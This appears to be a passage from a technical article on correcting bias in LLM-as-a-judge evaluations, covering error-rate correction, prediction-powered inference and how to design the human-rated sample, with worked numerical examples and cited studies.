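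With 218 questions and five answers each, the 90% interval extends 2.9 points on either side of the observed gain. The benchmark therefore can't show that two methods are within 2 points of each other, even if their total scores are identical. That would take about 450 questions with identical scores, and more if the scores differed.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence bounds set in advance with resampling of whole questions. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any apparent difference must be false. The same check would reveal whether a procedure reports answer noise as a gain, as a t-test across judge runs can.

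## Correcting judge scores with a sample of human ratings

A paired test across questions accounts for noise but not for bias in the judge's scores. If the judge is more lenient towards one method, the test can show a gain that doesn't exist, and adding questions makes the false gain look more certain. Researchers can correct for this bias if people also rate some of the answers.

### A significant gain from nothing

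Suppose methods A and B each answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers from either method. It also accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, because B's are more detailed and the judge favours detail. The judged accuracies are

A: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

B: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66.

B appears to lead by 4 points. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of this gap is about 1.5 points even without pairing, so the p-value is about 0.008.

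### Correction by error rates

Let θ be a method's true accuracy, g the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judged accuracy is

p = θg + (1 − θ)f.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (g − f).

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. People mark a sample of answers as right or wrong, and the researcher calculates what share of each kind the judge accepted. In the example, the correction gives (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60 for A and (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60 for B, so the false gain disappears.

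Human labels are expensive, so a researcher may estimate one pair of error rates from both methods' answers together. The pooled f is then 0.25, and the corrected accuracies are 56.9% for A and 63.1% for B, so the false gain grows from 4 points to 6.2. With shared rates, the corrected gap is the judged gap divided by g − f. This difference is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so the correction enlarges every gap, real or false.

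Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real text-only data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read two models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions, but not their final answers, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right option. These verdicts were checked against an answer key. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers alone put Gemma 3 12B 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

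Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Mistral Large accepted 75% of Gemma's right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about Gemma's accuracy.

Pooling the rates isn't safe even when they don't differ significantly between methods. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the difference in g − f between them was not significant. Shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

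### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The error rates come from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain too. If the judge scores n answers, and people separately label m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²g(1 − g)/m₁] / (g − f)².

The first term shrinks as the judge scores more answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. Dividing by (g − f)² multiplies all three by 2.0 for method A and 2.8 for method B.

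Suppose that, for each method, the judge scores 2,000 answers and people label another 200, of which 120 are right and 80 wrong. The table shows the typical result of each way of estimating B's gain, without pairing.

| Estimate of B's gain | Typical result | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 4.0 points | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Pooled error rates | 6.2 points | 1.5 to 10.8 |
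| Separate error rates | 0.0 points | −11.9 to 11.9 |
| Human labels alone | 0.0 points | −9.6 to 9.6 |

The human labels alone give a narrower interval than the correction that uses them, so this judge adds nothing useful here. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the correction does better than human labels alone only if the judge's accuracy is above about 85%, even with unlimited judge scores. If the judge is 90% accurate, the correction helps only when the method's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

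They also tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a text-only benchmark. None was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on AlpacaEval, another text benchmark. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, their corrected intervals for six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But the intervals spanned 18 to 27 points, far too wide to detect a gain of a point or two.

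### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate method is unwieldy for graded scores. MM-Vet's scale has 11 steps, so a full correction would require 110 error rates for each method. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by estimating only the judge's average error.

Let jᵢ be the difference between B's and A's judge scores on question i, and hᵢ the difference between their human scores. The judge scores all N questions, and people rate both answers on a random subset of n. The corrected gain is

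gain = (mean of j over all N questions) + (mean of h − j over the n rated questions).

The second part estimates how much the judge favours A over B, and is negative if the judge favours B. The judge's bias cancels on average, so the researcher doesn't need to know its cause.

Suppose B leads by an average of 3.0 points in the judge's scores over 218 questions. On a random 50 of those questions, B's average lead is 4.0 points in the judge's scores and 0.5 in the human ratings. The mean of h − j is −3.5, so the corrected gain is 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 points.

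With σ_h² for the variance of the human differences and σ_e² for the variance of h − j,

Var(gain) = σ_h²/N + σ_e²(1/n − 1/N).

The first term is the variance that would remain if people rated every question. The second is the variance added by rating only some of them, and it is small when the judge's errors are similar from question to question. A judge that always favours B by 5 points adds no variance, because a few human ratings are enough to measure that error. In the example, standard deviations of 0.41 for h and 0.30 for h − j give a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 5.8 points when using the 50 human-rated questions alone.

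The method also works for right-or-wrong scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the method has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. In the 62% against 66% example, its typical interval runs from −8.3 to 8.3 points, slightly narrower than the interval from human labels alone.

On Fiedler's mathematics questions, a refined version of the method correctly found almost no difference between the models. On the biology questions, it identified the better model but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. It was still the most reliable of the methods he compared.

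An advantage of error-rate correction is that researchers can reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the share of right answers differs between the labelled answers and the benchmark. But the judge must have the same error rates on the old and new answers. In the example, B's wrong answers are more detailed than A's, so labels from A's answers would give the wrong rates for B.

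### When the judge saves human ratings

If the judge's errors vary too much, adding its scores makes the result less precise than the human ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge's scores a weight λ:

gain = (mean of h over the n rated questions) + λ × (mean of j over all N questions − mean of j over the n rated questions).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight, n human-rated questions are worth

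n_eff = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

questions rated without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge differences. The table shows what 50 human-rated questions are worth.

| Correlation ρ | ρ² | Value with 218 questions in total | Value with 2,000 questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 62 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 80 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 133 | 238 |

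Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. The relevant correlation is between score differences. It can be lower than the correlation between single scores, which also reflects the judge's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones.

Some recent judges fall below the lower limit. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of about 55,000 human choices between text answers. If wins are evenly split, that implies a correlation of about 0.37, so even with unlimited judge verdicts, 100 human choices would be only as informative as about 115 human choices alone. The study therefore trains a classifier to find the comparisons on which the judge is likely to agree with people.

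Confirming a small gain takes many human ratings, even with a very good judge. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 0.41, detecting a true gain of 1.5 points 80% of the time would take about 5,900 human-rated questions without a judge. If the judge's differences had a correlation of 0.9 with the human ones and it could score unlimited further questions, people would still have to rate about 1,100.

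### A length-biased judge

In September 2026, Arawjo illustrated the correction with an example of a small evaluation. A student is building a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews, and adds style rules to the prompt to make the feedback plainer. The student generates feedback on 60 practice sessions with and without the rules, and a judge scores each text out of 25. The scores are synthetic, so the true gain is known to be 1.5 points.

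The judge scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.15 to 0.98, which is no real difference. The rules had made the feedback shorter, and the judge gave longer feedback higher scores, which cancelled the improvement.

The student then rated a random sample of 15 items per condition without knowing which version each came from. The intraclass correlation between the judge and the student was 0.83, which would normally suggest a trustworthy judge. After correction with evalstats, the plainer version led by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Across 60 simulated repetitions, the average gain was 0.24 points without the correction and 1.46 with it, and the correction changed the verdict in about 63% of cases.

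The example shows that the method can recover a gain hidden by bias, but 15 ratings per condition is the smallest number evalstats accepts. Arawjo recommends at least 30.

He also tested the correction on 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, did differ significantly (p = 0.0002), even though the judges' agreement with human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard (weighted kappa of 0.66). After correction with human ratings of 30 essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of those essays, the corrected scores still showed a false significant difference 3.7% of the time, as often as the human ratings alone. Adding the judges'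 scores made 30 human ratings about as precise as 47 without them.

In Arawjo's simulations with scores from 1 to 5, several measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90 when the risk of a false finding was highest. This is likely because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's scores have little noise.

No published study appears to have applied either correction to free-text answers about images. The formulas would work the same way, but the savings depend on how closely the judge's scores correlate with human ratings. For the three multimodal judges that Kumar and colleagues tested, this correlation was 0.30 to 0.46, so ρ² was only 0.09 to 0.21. Newer judges may correlate more closely.

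### Designing the human-rated subset

Software should pick the questions at random from the whole benchmark, and people should rate both methods' answers to each one, so 50 questions take 100 ratings. If several questions share an image, it is safer to pick images at random and include every question about each one.

Choosing questions for human rating because of their scores biases the correction. For example, if a researcher checks only the questions on which the judge put B far ahead, some of those leads will be due to luck. Human ratings would then show smaller leads even if the judge were unbiased, and the correction would unfairly penalise B. Most versions of the method assume that the choice doesn't depend on earlier results, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models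 to compare next.

Raters shouldn't know which method produced an answer. If they expect the new method to be better and score it generously, the correction will add their preference to the result. Shuffling the answers and hiding the methods' names reduces this risk.

Raters also need to see the image. Without it, they can't tell a correct detail from an invented one and may reward detail as the judge does. In the 62% against 66% example, they might accept more of B's wrong answers than A's, and the correction would leave part of the false gain in place.

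People and the judge should use the same rubric. If the judge scores correctness while people score general helpfulness, the corrected result measures the change in helpfulness, and using the judge's scores will probably save fewer human ratings.

Researchers must also base the correction on rated answers that they did not use to improve the judge's prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions only reduce precision, provided the predictions are made independently of the labelled data. If researchers adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with 50 human ratings, the judge will look more accurate on those 50 answers than on the rest, so a correction based on them will be too small.

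A judge that agrees with every human label in a small sample may still make mistakes on other answers. The interval from Lee and colleagues allows for this by adding one imaginary accepted answer and one imaginary rejected answer to each group of human labels.

### When human raters err

Human ratings contain errors too. In *LPOI* (2025), which presents a training method for multimodal models, three crowd workers saw the image for each of 80 image-question pairs and compared pairs of answers for accuracy. Their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

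If raters giving graded scores are as likely to score an answer too high as too low, the corrected gain is still right on average, but its interval is wider. According to Arawjo, the correction requires randomly chosen ratings, not error-free ones. With right-or-wrong labels, equal error rates for the two methods being compared shrink a real gain but don't create a false one. For example, if raters mislabel 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a true gain of 4 points shrinks to 3.6.

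Errors that favour one method are more serious. Suppose raters accept every right answer, but also 5% of A's wrong answers and 10% of B's. Their labels would put A's accuracy at 62% and B's at 64%. Either correction would reproduce this false gain of 2 points, which is half the judge's original error but still large enough to publish. Lee and colleagues likewise treat human labels as the truth and assume that people have already resolved any disagreements.

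The correction is therefore worthwhile if people's errors differ less between the methods than the judge's do. This is plausible when raters can look up facts and check each claim against the image, but less so when they are rushed or lack the expertise to read a medical scan. Having two people rate some of the answers independently shows how often they disagree, but doesn't reveal a preference they share. An expert can settle their disagreements.
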